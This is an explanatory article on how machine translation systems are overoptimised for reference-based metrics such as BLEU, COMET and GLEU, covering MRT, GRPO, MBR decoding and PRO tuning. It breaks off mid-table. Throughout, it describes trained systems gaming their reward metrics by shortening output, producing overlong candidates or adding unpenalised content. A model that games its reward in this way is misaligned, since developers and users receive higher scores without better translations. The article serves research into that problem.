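# Overoptimisation of reference-based metrics in machine translation

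## Reference metrics and how translation systems are optimised for them

Researchers judge machine translation systems mostly with metrics, which are formulas or neural networks that score each translation. Most metrics compare the translation with a reference, which is a translation of the same text that usually comes from a human translator. Developers can also optimise for the score, either by training a system to raise it or by having the system produce many versions of a sentence and keeping the one that scores best. Whether this improves the translations depends on how closely the metric follows quality on the outputs that optimisation produces, and a metric that works well on ordinary translations can fail on those. If the score keeps rising but the quality does not, the result is called overoptimisation.

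### Scoring against a reference

Human judgement is the standard for translation quality, but it is slow and expensive and requires trained professionals (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022, *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*). A reference translation only has to be paid for once and can then be used to score any number of outputs within seconds, so a team can test every new version of its system against it.

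A sentence rarely has only one good translation. The test data of Amrhein and Sennrich include a German sentence about a musician called Green, for which the human reference reads "Green left the band three years after it was formed, in 1970". One machine output was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970", which is a little stiff but keeps all the facts. A metric that counts shared words and phrases would penalise this rewording much more than a copy of the reference with one wrong digit in the year. A useful metric has to penalise the wrong year more than the rewording.

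BLEU, which dates from 2002, is a lexical metric: it counts shared words. As late as 2023 Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, still called it the most widely used metric for translation. Its unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. For each n from one to four, BLEU takes the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in a reference, summed over all sentences of the test set:

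$$p_n=\frac{\text{matched n-grams in the output}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

An n-gram counts as matched at most as often as it occurs in a reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\tfrac14\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad \text{BP}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c\le r\end{cases}$$

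Here c is the total length of the output and r is the total length of the references. Without the penalty, a system could score well by producing only a few words that were very likely to match the references. The penalty applies only to output shorter than the references, which matters once developers tune a system on BLEU.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in MT Research* gives an example translation of 18 tokens (words and punctuation marks). It matches its references in 15 of 18 single tokens, 10 of 17 pairs, 5 of 16 triples and 3 of 15 runs of four. The precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20, and their geometric mean is 0.42, which is also the BLEU score if the reference is no longer than the translation. With a 20-token reference, the brevity penalty would be about 0.89 and the score would drop to 0.37.

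One mismatched word in the middle of a sentence breaks one unigram, two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, so an antonym lowers the score exactly as much as a synonym. Training also needs a score for every sentence, but a sentence with no matching 4-gram has a BLEU of zero, however good the rest is. Researchers get round this by adding small constants to the counts, which gives a metric called smoothed sentence-level BLEU.

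chrF does the same kind of counting with characters: it combines the precision and the recall of character n-grams, usually up to length six, in an F-score that gives recall twice the importance of precision. A wrong word ending costs less in chrF than in BLEU, because most of the word's characters still match.

### How people rate translations

The newer metrics learn from human ratings, so the rating protocols shape both what a metric measures and the evidence researchers use to check it.

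In side-by-side rating, the rater sees the source and two or more translations together, and either picks the best one or grades each on the same scale. This works well for deciding whether one system is better than another, but it gives little information about what went wrong in the worse one.

In direct assessment (DA), human raters score each segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 100. WMT, the annual conference whose competitions set most of the field's benchmarks, used a variant of DA from 2017, according to *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024). One rater may give 70 to a translation that another would give 85. Where a segment had few ratings, WMT therefore converted the scores into rankings and, as Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) explain in *COMET*, discarded pairs of translations whose scores were 25 points or less apart.

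Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work. A trained rater marks each error and assigns it a type, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The score is a weighted sum of the errors. Under the weights that Google researchers set out in 2021, a minor error adds 1 point, a major error 5, a minor punctuation error 0.1, and a segment that isn't a translation at all 25. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag used this scheme in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024), where each segment scores between 0 and 25 and lower is better. They also had the same rater mark all candidate translations of a given source, so that a strict rater could not put one system at a disadvantage. Unbabel, the translation company where Rei and colleagues worked, used another version of MQM. It gave minor, major and critical errors weights of 1, 5 and 10, adjusted for sentence length and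 subtracted the result from 100, so that higher was better.

Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper compromise. Raters mark each faulty span of text as minor or major, without naming the type of error, and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. WMT has since replaced direct assessment with MQM and ESA, though *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* notes that direct assessments are still the most plentiful data for training metrics. This may matter for overoptimisation because a rater who gives only an overall score can easily fail to penalise a wrong date in a fluent sentence, and a metric trained on such scores gets little evidence that dates are important.

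### Learned metrics and quality estimation

A learned metric is a neural network whose training consists of predicting human ratings of past translations. COMET is the best-known family. The 2020 version takes the source, the translation and the reference as input. A multilingual language model, XLM-RoBERTa, first turns every word into a vector and then averages the words of each text, which leaves one vector each for the source (s), the translation (h) and the reference (r). A small network receives the combination

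$$[\,h;\; r;\; h\odot s;\; h\odot r;\; |h-s|;\; |h-r|\,]$$

where ⊙ stands for multiplication component by component. These are the translation and the reference themselves, together with several measures of how the translation relates to the other two texts. The network's output is the score, and training minimises its squared distance from the human rating. A second version of COMET learns from pairs of translations instead: training pulls the better one closer to the source and reference than the worse one. It is worth keeping in mind that the whole sentence ends up in a single averaged vector. One digit is a small part of such an average, and this could be one reason why COMET later proved insensitive to wrong numbers.

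Rei and colleagues tested COMET on pairs of translations from WMT 2019 that human raters had ranked. They scored each metric by the share of pairs it put in the raters' order minus the share it did not. From English into German, BLEU scored 0.248, chrF 0.321 and the best COMET model 0.427. This means that BLEU ordered about 62 per cent of the pairs correctly and COMET about 71 per cent, which still leaves more than a quarter in the wrong order. The pairs also came from ordinary competition systems, none of which had been trained using COMET. Agreement with raters on such pairs does not establish that a metric is reliable on sentences unlike its training data, and optimisation can produce such sentences.

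The main learned metrics differ in what they take as input and in the ratings behind them:

| Metric | Input besides the translation | Pretrained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | reference | BERT | direct assessments and synthetic sentence pairs |
| COMET (2020) | source and reference | XLM-RoBERTa | direct assessments, MQM, or the amount of editing a translation needed |
| CometKiwi | source | RemBERT | direct assessments |
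| MetricX-24 | source, reference or both | mT5 | direct assessments, MQM and synthetic examples |

BLEURT does not use the source, so it cannot correct for a wrong or loose reference. Later versions of COMET added more detailed supervision. COMET-22, as *ACES* (2022) describes it, combines a model trained on direct assessments with a second one, trained on MQM, that also labels each word as OK or bad. Its successor, described in *xCOMET* (2023), detects error spans as well as giving a score. Google's MetricX predicts an error score on the MQM scale, so lower is better, although researchers who use it as a reward usually flip the sign. The newest version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), builds on the language model Gemma 3 instead of mT5. It clearly beat MetricX-24 at scoring single segments, but the results for ranking whole systems were mixed.

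CometKiwi is a quality estimation (QE) metric, which scores a translation from the source alone, without a reference (*MetaMetrics-MT*, 2024). MetricX-24 can work with or without a reference. It was trained on examples of both kinds, which according to *MetricX-24* (2024) helped the model rely less on poor-quality references. QE appeals to developers because it lets them use any text in any language as training material, including languages with hardly any human translations, but it leaves no human translation to constrain the output.

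### Raising the expected score

A translation model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The probability of a whole translation y of a source x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, and reinforcement learning calls the distribution π the policy. Ordinary training raises the probability of the reference translations, token by token. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, repeat two criticisms of this method. The model is trained to continue correct beginnings of sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain errors. The training loss is also calculated word by word, whereas the metric scores whole sentences.

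The alternative is to raise the metric score that the model's own translations earn on average:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

R is the reward, which here is the metric score. For a reference-based metric, R also depends on the reference for x. Shen and colleagues wrote the objective with the opposite sign, as an expected loss, or "risk". A decade later, *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used the same expectation to train large language models, with a quality estimation (QE) metric as the main part of R.

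Nobody can compute J exactly, since the number of possible translations grows exponentially with their length. BLEU adds a second obstacle: it consists of counts, so it has no useful derivative with respect to the weights. The policy gradient deals with both. Because the derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, the gradient of J is itself an average over translations that the model can sample:

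$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model samples a translation, the metric scores it, and the update changes the probability of that translation in proportion to its score. Subtracting a baseline from R, typically the expected score for that source, removes much of the noise in the gradient without changing its average. The update then makes a translation more probable if it scores above the baseline and less probable if it scores below.

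This formula does not require access to the metric's internals, so it works with any metric. But the update contains no information about why an output scored well, because the score applies to the whole sentence. Suppose a translation scores well for its phrasing but ends with an invented clause that the metric does not penalise. The update then makes both the phrasing and the clause more probable. If sentences with an invented clause score even slightly higher than sentences without one, the system will learn to add such clauses more often.

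The approximations in common use differ mainly in which translations they compare. Minimum risk training (MRT) works with a limited set S of candidates for each source and treats them as if no other translations existed. It rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$Q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

and maximises the average of R under Q. The exponent α controls how sharply Q concentrates on the most probable candidates. Shen and colleagues drew up to 100 samples per sentence, put the reference itself into the set, and found that more samples brought no significant gain. Yan and colleagues used 12 candidates from beam search, a procedure that keeps several of the most probable partial translations at each step.

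A small example from Shen and colleagues, with the signs reversed, has three candidates that score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected score of 0.50. Moving the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 raises it to 0.83. To see how training gets there, one can differentiate the average of R under Q, which gives

$$\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y\mid x)\,\big(R(x,y)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

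where R̄ is the current average, 0.50 at the start. The baseline has appeared without anyone putting it in. The first candidate lies above it and gains probability, the second lies below it and loses, and the third sits exactly on the average and for the moment gets no push at all. Since Q depends only on the ratios between the candidates' probabilities, the objective does nothing to fix how probable the whole set is compared with everything outside it.

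Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is the method behind most of the recent work with large language models. The AI company DeepSeek introduced it in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. Its predecessor PPO obtains the baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the reward and that, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) remarks, is typically as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without the critic. It samples a group of G outputs for the same source and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

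$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This number, the advantage, replaces R in the update. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than older methods, because an output's advantage is defined only relative to its group.

With the scores from the example above, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5, the advantages are 1.36, −1.02 and −0.34. Scores of 0.810, 0.803 and 0.805 give the same three advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales every group to the same spread. In the first case the metric separates a good translation from two poor ones. In the second, the 0.007 gap between the highest and lowest scores may only reflect a quirk of the metric, yet the training signal is just as strong. When all outputs in a group are about equally good, GRPO can therefore end up training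 on whatever small differences in score remain.

The full objective has two restraints on the size of the changes. With ρ for the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it, it reads

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The clipping removes any incentive to change a probability by more than a factor of 1 ± ε on one batch of samples. The last term penalises distance from π₀, a frozen copy of the starting model. (The literature calls π₀ the reference model, but the term is unrelated to reference translations.) Only the penalty limits overoptimisation throughout training, since many clipped steps can still add up to a large change. Liu and colleagues sampled 8 outputs per source and set ε to 0.2 and β to 0.01.

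*OR Else* (2026) cites the finding that standard GRPO has a bias that can favour increasingly long responses, which a corrected variant called Dr. GRPO addresses. If translations grow longer under GRPO, the metric may therefore not be the only cause.

### Choosing among samples

A developer can also optimise for a metric without any training. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which was common in the days of statistical translation and came back with neural models, samples many translations of a sentence and then selects one of them:

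$$y^{*}=\underset{h\in C}{\arg\max}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{h'\in S}u(h,h')$$

C is the set of candidates and u is the utility metric. The second argument of u is normally a human reference, but none exists when a system translates a new text, so the other samples, S, serve as pseudo-references. Amrhein and Sennrich used the same 100 samples as candidates and pseudo-references, which requires up to 10,000 comparisons per sentence. When COMET is the utility metric, it takes the source as a third input.

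This method selects by consensus. A sample that differs from most of the others is probably a mistake, and its average score will be low. But the consensus covers only differences that affect the metric's score. If u barely changes when a name is wrong, it hardly helps that 90 of the 100 samples have the name right. QE decoding, a simpler related method, picks the sample with the best QE score and needs one metric call per sample.

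MBR decoding does less damage than training can, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and can only pick translations that the model already produces now and then. In training, each update changes what the model will sample next, and over thousands of updates a sentence that was once very rare can become the usual output. MBR decoding is still not safe, because with a large sample it searches quite hard for high scores. Kovacs and colleagues describe the consequence as metric bias, meaning that the utility metric and others like it overestimate the quality of the translations that the utility metric helped to choose.

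### When score and quality part

Overoptimisation begins when further optimisation still raises the metric but no longer improves the translations, as competent human raters would judge them. Raters can compare the optimised translations with those of a baseline, usually greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable token at each step. They may find that quality has risen with the score, though perhaps by less than the score suggests. They may find no difference, in which case the whole gain in the metric is metric bias. Or they may find that the translations have become worse. A single training run can pass through all of these stages in turn.

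The optimised metric's curve looks much the same in each case, so it doesn't show which one has occurred. A second metric helps, but less so if it is closely related to the first. Yan and colleagues trained translation models on different metrics and found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to move together. This was true of BLEURT and BERTScore, which both build on BERT, and of COMET and UniTE, which both build on XLM-RoBERTa. Human raters are a better test, but many studies of optimised systems have used none, and a rater who gives only a quick overall impression can miss the same errors as the metric. Optimisation has so far shown that metrics can miss problems with translation length, numbers and names, content unsupported by the source, untranslated words, and output in the wrong language.

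## BLEU tuning and the length of translations

Before neural networks became standard, most machine translation was statistical. A statistical system assembled each translation from short phrases in its training data and ranked the candidates by a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of each phrase translation, a language model's score for fluency, and the number of words. In a separate step called tuning, an algorithm searched for the weights that gave the best BLEU score on a small set of sentences with reference translations. Because word count was one of the features, changing that one weight could make all the translations longer or shorter.

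For years the usual algorithm was minimum error rate training (MERT), which is a different method from MRT. MERT translates the tuning sentences, lists the best candidates for each, and finds the weights under which the top candidates reach the highest BLEU over the whole set. It then repeats the process with the new weights. MERT can handle only a small number of weights. Pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), introduced in 2011, can handle thousands because it treats tuning as classification. For each sentence, PRO draws 5,000 random pairs of candidates, drops those whose scores differ by 0.05 or less, keeps the 50 pairs with the largest difference, and trains a classifier to put the higher-scoring candidate first. To score single sentences, PRO uses BLEU+1, a smoothed version of BLEU.

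Systems tuned with PRO (pairwise ranking optimization) tended to produce translations that were too short. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) attributed most of the problem to the tuning objective, BLEU+1, which smooths BLEU's n-gram precision but not its brevity penalty, and scores each sentence separately.

### Why BLEU+1 favours short output

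BLEU+1 adds one to the numerator and the denominator of each n-gram precision:

$$p_n=\frac{m_n+1}{h_n+1}$$

Here m is the number of matching n-grams and h is the number of n-grams in the candidate. The brevity penalty is unchanged.

Suppose the reference is "the talks will probably resume on Monday", which has seven words. One candidate drops two of them, including "probably", and so presents a likely event as a certain one. The other is a correct paraphrase that is one word longer than the reference. Both have the same number of matches:

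| | "talks will resume on Monday" | "the talks are likely to resume on Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 5 | 8 |
| Matches for n = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Smoothed precisions | 6/6, 4/5, 2/4, 1/3 | 6/9, 4/8, 2/7, 1/6 |
| Geometric mean | 0.604 | 0.355 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.670 | 1 |
| **BLEU+1** | **0.405** | **0.355** |
| Brevity penalty, reference counted as 8 words | 0.549 | 1 |
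| **BLEU+1 with that penalty** | **0.332** | **0.355** |

Unsmoothed BLEU would give both candidates zero because neither has a matching 4-gram. BLEU+1 ranks the short one first, partly because the added match raises its 4-gram precision to 1/3 and that of the long one to only 1/6. Smoothing also favours the shorter candidate when both start from the same nonzero precision. Two matches out of four become 3/5, or 0.60, while four out of eight become 5/9, or 0.56.

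The extra matching n-gram that BLEU+1 adds would have to occur in the reference, which would make the reference one word longer. BLEU+1 therefore computes its precisions as if the reference had eight words but applies the brevity penalty for seven. If the penalty also assumes eight words, the correct paraphrase gets the higher score.

Scoring sentence by sentence adds to the bias. The original BLEU sums lengths over the whole test set, so a long translation can make up for a short one. If two references have ten words each and the outputs have eight and twelve, the totals match and there is no penalty. When the sentences are scored separately, the eight-word output's score is multiplied by 0.78, while the twelve-word output gets no bonus for its length. An output longer than its reference usually loses precision, so it is safer for each output to be slightly short, and these shortfalls add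 up over a corpus.

### The cost in BLEU, and the repairs

Nakov and colleagues tuned Arabic–English systems on NIST data, which had four references per sentence, and on IWSLT data, which consisted of TED talks and had one. They also ran the IWSLT experiment with the tuning and test sets swapped. On the three tuning sets, PRO's output was 0.981, 0.958 and 0.952 times as long as the references, whereas MERT's ratios were 0.997, 1.005 and 1.003.

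On the IWSLT tuning set, PRO scored higher than MERT on average sentence-level BLEU, the metric it was optimising (32.03 against 31.63), but lower on BLEU over the whole set (26.96 against 27.24). This is overoptimisation of one metric as measured by a closely related one. Nakov and colleagues did not ask human raters whether the short translations were worse.

To find out whether the algorithm or the objective made translations too short, they swapped the objectives of PRO and MIRA, another algorithm for tuning large numbers of weights. MIRA normally scores each sentence together with a running record of recent ones, which approximates BLEU over a whole corpus, and its length ratios were close to 1. With sentence-level BLEU+1, its ratios fell to between 0.974 and 0.986. PRO with a corpus-style BLEU reached 1.000 on all three tuning sets. The objective was therefore the main cause, but PRO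 itself probably contributed a little, because its output was still somewhat shorter than MIRA's when both used BLEU+1.

The repairs mostly changed BLEU+1. "Grounding" subtracts the precision score that a candidate of the same length would get with no matches at all, which in the example above is 0.23 for five words and 0.13 for eight. "Unclipping" lets the brevity penalty rise above 1, so that it becomes a bonus for long output. Each cell below gives the length ratio on the tuning set, then BLEU on the test set:

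| PRO's objective | NIST | IWSLT | IWSLT, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981; 48.45 | 0.958; 26.34 | 0.952; 26.45 |
| Unsmoothed BLEU | 0.987; 48.58 | 0.970; 26.46 | 0.953; 26.49 |
| Grounded | 0.986; 48.62 | 0.975; 26.48 | 0.967; 26.75 |
| Brevity penalty smoothed | 0.988; 48.65 | 0.987; 26.38 | 0.991; 27.10 |
| Smoothed and grounded | 0.992; 48.79 | 0.996; 26.33 | 1.003; 27.07 |
| Unclipped | 0.992; 48.81 | 1.024; 25.63 | 1.033; 26.40 |
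| Corpus-style BLEU | 1.000; 48.59 | 1.000; 26.20 | 1.000; 26.74 |

Smoothing the brevity penalty as well gained 0.65 BLEU in the best case. The largest gain on the NIST data was 0.37, from unclipping the penalty and also rescaling the reference length after each round. These gains are small, and no fix gained more than 0.14 on the IWSLT data in its original order. Unclipping made the translations too long on both IWSLT sets. When Nakov and colleagues added a more elaborate smoothing to the unclipped, rescaled version, the NIST translations became extremely long and their BLEU score fell by seven points.

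They advised trying several repairs and keeping the one with a length ratio closest to 1 on the tuning set. This only works if the test text resembles the tuning text. Two of the NIST test sets differ in how long the English references are relative to the Arabic, and even ordinary PRO produced translations that were too long on one when it was tuned on the other.

### When the candidates became too long

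Smoothing matters less in long sentences because one extra match makes little difference. In *A Tale about PRO and Monsters*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2013) therefore tried tuning on only the longer half of the NIST tuning sentences. They expected this to ease the length problem, but PRO's test score fell to 44.57 BLEU, about three points below MERT (47.53) and MIRA (47.80). They attribute the drop to very long, almost worthless candidate translations, which they call monsters.

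In the first round of one tuning run, the better candidate in each pair averaged 45.2 words and the worse one 44.6. The classifier therefore favoured longer output, and the new weights favoured it too strongly. The worse candidates averaged 70.5 words in the second round and 261 in the third, although the references had about 53. In the third round, the worse candidates' BLEU+1 was around 2 out of 100.

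PRO did not recover from this because it keeps the pairs with the largest difference in score, and almost any sensible translation paired with a 261-word jumble has a very large difference. It also carries candidates over between rounds, so the jumbles stayed in the pool. The classifier then had almost nothing useful to learn from, because telling a good translation from a jumble does not help it choose between two good ones. Over 25 rounds, the tuning score fluctuated but never exceeded that of the starting weights.

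This failure differs from the short translations. BLEU+1 correctly gave the jumbles low scores, and the problem came from how PRO used those scores to choose its training pairs. Nakov and colleagues confirmed this by applying their 2012 repair to BLEU+1. The score rose only to 45.71, and the overlong candidates remained. Rejecting pairs whose lengths differed by more than five words removed these candidates and gave 48.09 BLEU, with much less variation between runs. Choosing the 50 pairs at random worked nearly as well on the long sentences (47.87), but lowered the score by about 0.2 BLEU when they tuned on the full set, which had not had this problem.

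### What human raters preferred

BLEU scores could not show whether tuning on a different metric would have produced better translations. In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems with MERT on several metrics and paid online workers to compare the results. For each of 200 sentences per language pair, three workers saw a reference and two outputs and chose the output that was easier to read and better conveyed the reference's meaning.

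Two alternatives to BLEU were TERp, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, and METEOR, which matches single words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. METEOR gives most of its weight to recall, the share of the reference's words that the output contains, and so favours longer translations. Earlier research had found that both metrics agreed with human judgement better than BLEU did. But for Chinese, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned output to the TERp-tuned output 57.5 per cent of the time. For Arabic, they preferred it 62 per cent of the time to output tuned on an especially recall-heavy version of METEOR. Most of the other comparisons showed no clear preference, though the systems' automatic scores could differ widely. For Chinese, a METEOR-tuned system had an edit rate of about 85, against 77 for the BLEU-tuned one, yet the workers were almost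 evenly split between them.

Cer and colleagues concluded that developers should keep tuning with BLEU or its variant NIST. A year later Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer metric. They tuned French–English, Spanish–English and German–English systems on BLEU, on TER (the simpler predecessor of TERp) and on two versions of TESLA, a metric that recognises synonyms, gives little weight to function words such as "the", and emphasises recall. Four judges per language pair ranked the outputs for 200 sentences. They preferred the output tuned on the simpler TESLA to the BLEU-tuned output by 52 to 29 per cent for French, 51 to 31 for Spanish and 37 to 28 for German, with ties making up the rest. The German result is weaker because the judges for that pair agreed with one another only slightly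 more than chance would predict.

Averaged over the three language pairs, the BLEU-tuned systems produced 22.4 words per sentence and the TER-tuned systems 21.7, close to the 22 words of the human references. The TESLA-tuned systems produced about 26.5. By the standard of Nakov and colleagues, the BLEU-tuned output was the right length and the TESLA-tuned output was a fifth too long. But when Liu and colleagues read the translations, the BLEU-tuned ones seemed too short because they often left out small words that carried meaning. In one, the state could not be sure to act "without money", where the TESLA-tuned version had "without this money".

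A machine translation may need more words than a human one to say the same thing, in which case a length ratio of 1 is a poor target. But TESLA differs from BLEU in several ways besides its effect on length, and Liu and colleagues did not test length separately, so their result doesn't prove that the raters liked the extra words. They also did not repeat the comparison on a phrase-based system like the one Cer and colleagues used, where recall-heavy METEOR brought no benefit.

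### The same bias without tuning

Neural systems with beam search also tend to produce translations that are too short. Some researchers blamed beam search itself, because it looks for the single most probable output, and proposed MBR decoding instead. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this removed the bias. They trained Transformers, the standard neural architecture, for several language pairs, drew 100 samples per sentence, and let different lexical metrics choose among them. The average number of tokens per translation was:

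| | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, adjusted for length | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 11.54 | 14.45 | 8.17 | 19.59 |
| MBR with BLEU, add-k smoothing | 11.46 | 14.29 | 8.20 | 19.40 |
| MBR with chrF, precision favoured (β = 0.5) | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
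| MBR with chrF, balanced (β = 1) | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |
| MBR with chrF, recall favoured (β = 2) | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF, recall strongly favoured (β = 3) | 13.01 | 16.92 | 8.45 | 21.93 |
| MBR with METEOR | 12.23 | 15.29 | 8.26 | 20.38 |

For German–French, the output was 11 per cent shorter than the references when chrF favoured precision and 9 per cent longer when it strongly favoured recall. The translation model was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the utility metric. Random samples were close to the right length, so the model did not make the BLEU-chosen translations short either. The add-k row shows that smoothing made the output slightly shorter in three of the four language pairs, which slightly resembles PRO's problem.

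Müller and Sennrich also tried to balance precision and recall by averaging each comparison over both directions, using each of the two samples in turn as the pseudo-reference. The output was still shorter than the references, and they do not explain why. They also point out that although chrF agrees best with human raters when β is 2, that setting is not necessarily best for choosing translations.

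The utility metric also affected the choice of words. Beam search overuses common words and underuses rare ones, while random samples contain both at about the right rate. MBR decoding fell in between. A rare word appears in few samples, so a sample that contains it matches fewer of the others and gets a lower average score, even if the rare word is correct.

Selection by consensus can also reject a bad output that beam search would choose. Müller and Sennrich replaced some of the translations in the training data with untranslated copies of the source sentences. When about 10 per cent of the examples were copies, beam search left around half of the test sentences untranslated, while MBR decoding left fewer than 10 per cent untranslated. For Arabic–German, MBR decoding scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up between 5 and 25 per cent of the data. A copy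 can be the most probable single output and still differ from most of the samples, though consensus would not help if most of the samples were copies.

They found a similar effect with unfamiliar text. A German–English model trained on medical text hallucinated less with MBR decoding than with beam search when it translated IT manuals, legal texts, subtitles and the Koran, and its chrF score was higher in two of these four domains. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it had almost no character sequences in common with the reference, so the count covers complete failures but would miss an invented clause in an otherwise sound sentence. On familiar text, MBR decoding did not beat beam search. All these comparisons used automatic metrics, with no human raters.

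Amrhein and Sennrich have since built on the finding that MBR decoding inherits the biases of its utility metric, and used MBR decoding to search for unknown weaknesses in COMET. The length figures come from statistical systems and from Transformers of 2021, and none of these experiments included a large language model. The arithmetic of BLEU+1 is the same for any system, so training a language model on that score would also reward it for leaving words out. It is harder to predict how much the model would leave out, because GRPO can also make outputs longer.

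## Google's 2016 system: reinforcement learning on a BLEU-like reward

Training a neural system on a metric adjusts the whole network, so it can change anything about the translations, whereas tuning a statistical system changed the weights of its features but not its phrase translations. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained neural systems this way at Facebook for translation, summarisation and image captioning, with BLEU or the summarisation metric ROUGE as the reward. They could not start from an untrained network because, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, random output would almost never earn a reward. Their method, MIXER, therefore began with a model trained in the usual way and let it move gradually away from that starting point.

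A year later, Google tried reinforcement learning on GNMT, the neural system it had built for its translation service. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a recurrent network with eight layers that encode the source sentence and eight that generate the translation. For English–French, ordinary training on 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 graphics processors, and reinforcement learning took another three. Unlike most teams that trained on BLEU, Google also asked human raters whether the translations had improved.

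### GLEU and the mixed objective

BLEU is a measure for whole test sets, and Wu, Schuster and colleagues considered it unsuitable as a reward for single sentences. They replaced it with a score they called GLEU, which pools all n-grams of one to four tokens, computes their precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two:

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\Big(\frac{m}{h},\,\frac{m}{r}\Big)=\frac{m}{\max(h,r)}$$

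Here m is the number of matching n-grams, h the number in the output and r the number in the reference. A sentence with no matching 4-gram can still get a reasonable GLEU score, and GLEU correlated well with BLEU over a whole corpus.

The reference from the BLEU+1 example, "the talks will probably resume on Monday", contains 22 such n-grams. Three possible outputs score as follows:

| Output | N-grams | Matches | Precision | Recall | GLEU |
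|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "talks will resume on Monday" | 14 | 9 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| "the talks are likely to resume on Monday" | 26 | 9 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| "the talks will not resume on Monday" | 22 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

GLEU removes one incentive to shorten translations. Dropping a word that doesn't match raises the precision under BLEU+1, but under GLEU it gains nothing if the output is already shorter than the reference, because the divisor stays at 22. GLEU still only counts matches, though, so the output that reverses the meaning scores far above the correct paraphrase. In *Beyond BLEU*, Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues criticise BLEU as a reward on similar grounds, because it gives no partial credit and can penalise a correct translation for using different words from the reference.

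To stabilise training, Wu, Schuster and colleagues added the reward to the ordinary training objective:

$$\lambda\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_i^{*}\mid x_i)\;+\;\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\text{GLEU}(y,y_i^{*})\big]$$

where y* is the reference and λ is 0.017. They sampled 15 translations per source and subtracted their mean reward as a baseline. The weight λ looks negligible, but the log-probability of a sentence adds up over its tokens. At roughly −1.5 per token, which is about what the English–French model reached on its development set, a 25-token sentence contributes −0.6 to the first term. That is on the same scale as the reward, which lies between 0 and 1. The model therefore had a steady incentive to stay close to human translations while it raised its GLEU score.

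### Higher BLEU without better ratings

Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of single English–French models by about one point. For English–German, it added about 0.4 on the development set but nothing on the test set. The effect was similar for ensembles, which combine the predictions of eight separately trained models:

| | BLEU before | BLEU after | Human score before | Human score after |
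|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French, single model | 38.95 | 39.92 | | |
| English–German, single model | 24.67 | 24.60 | | |
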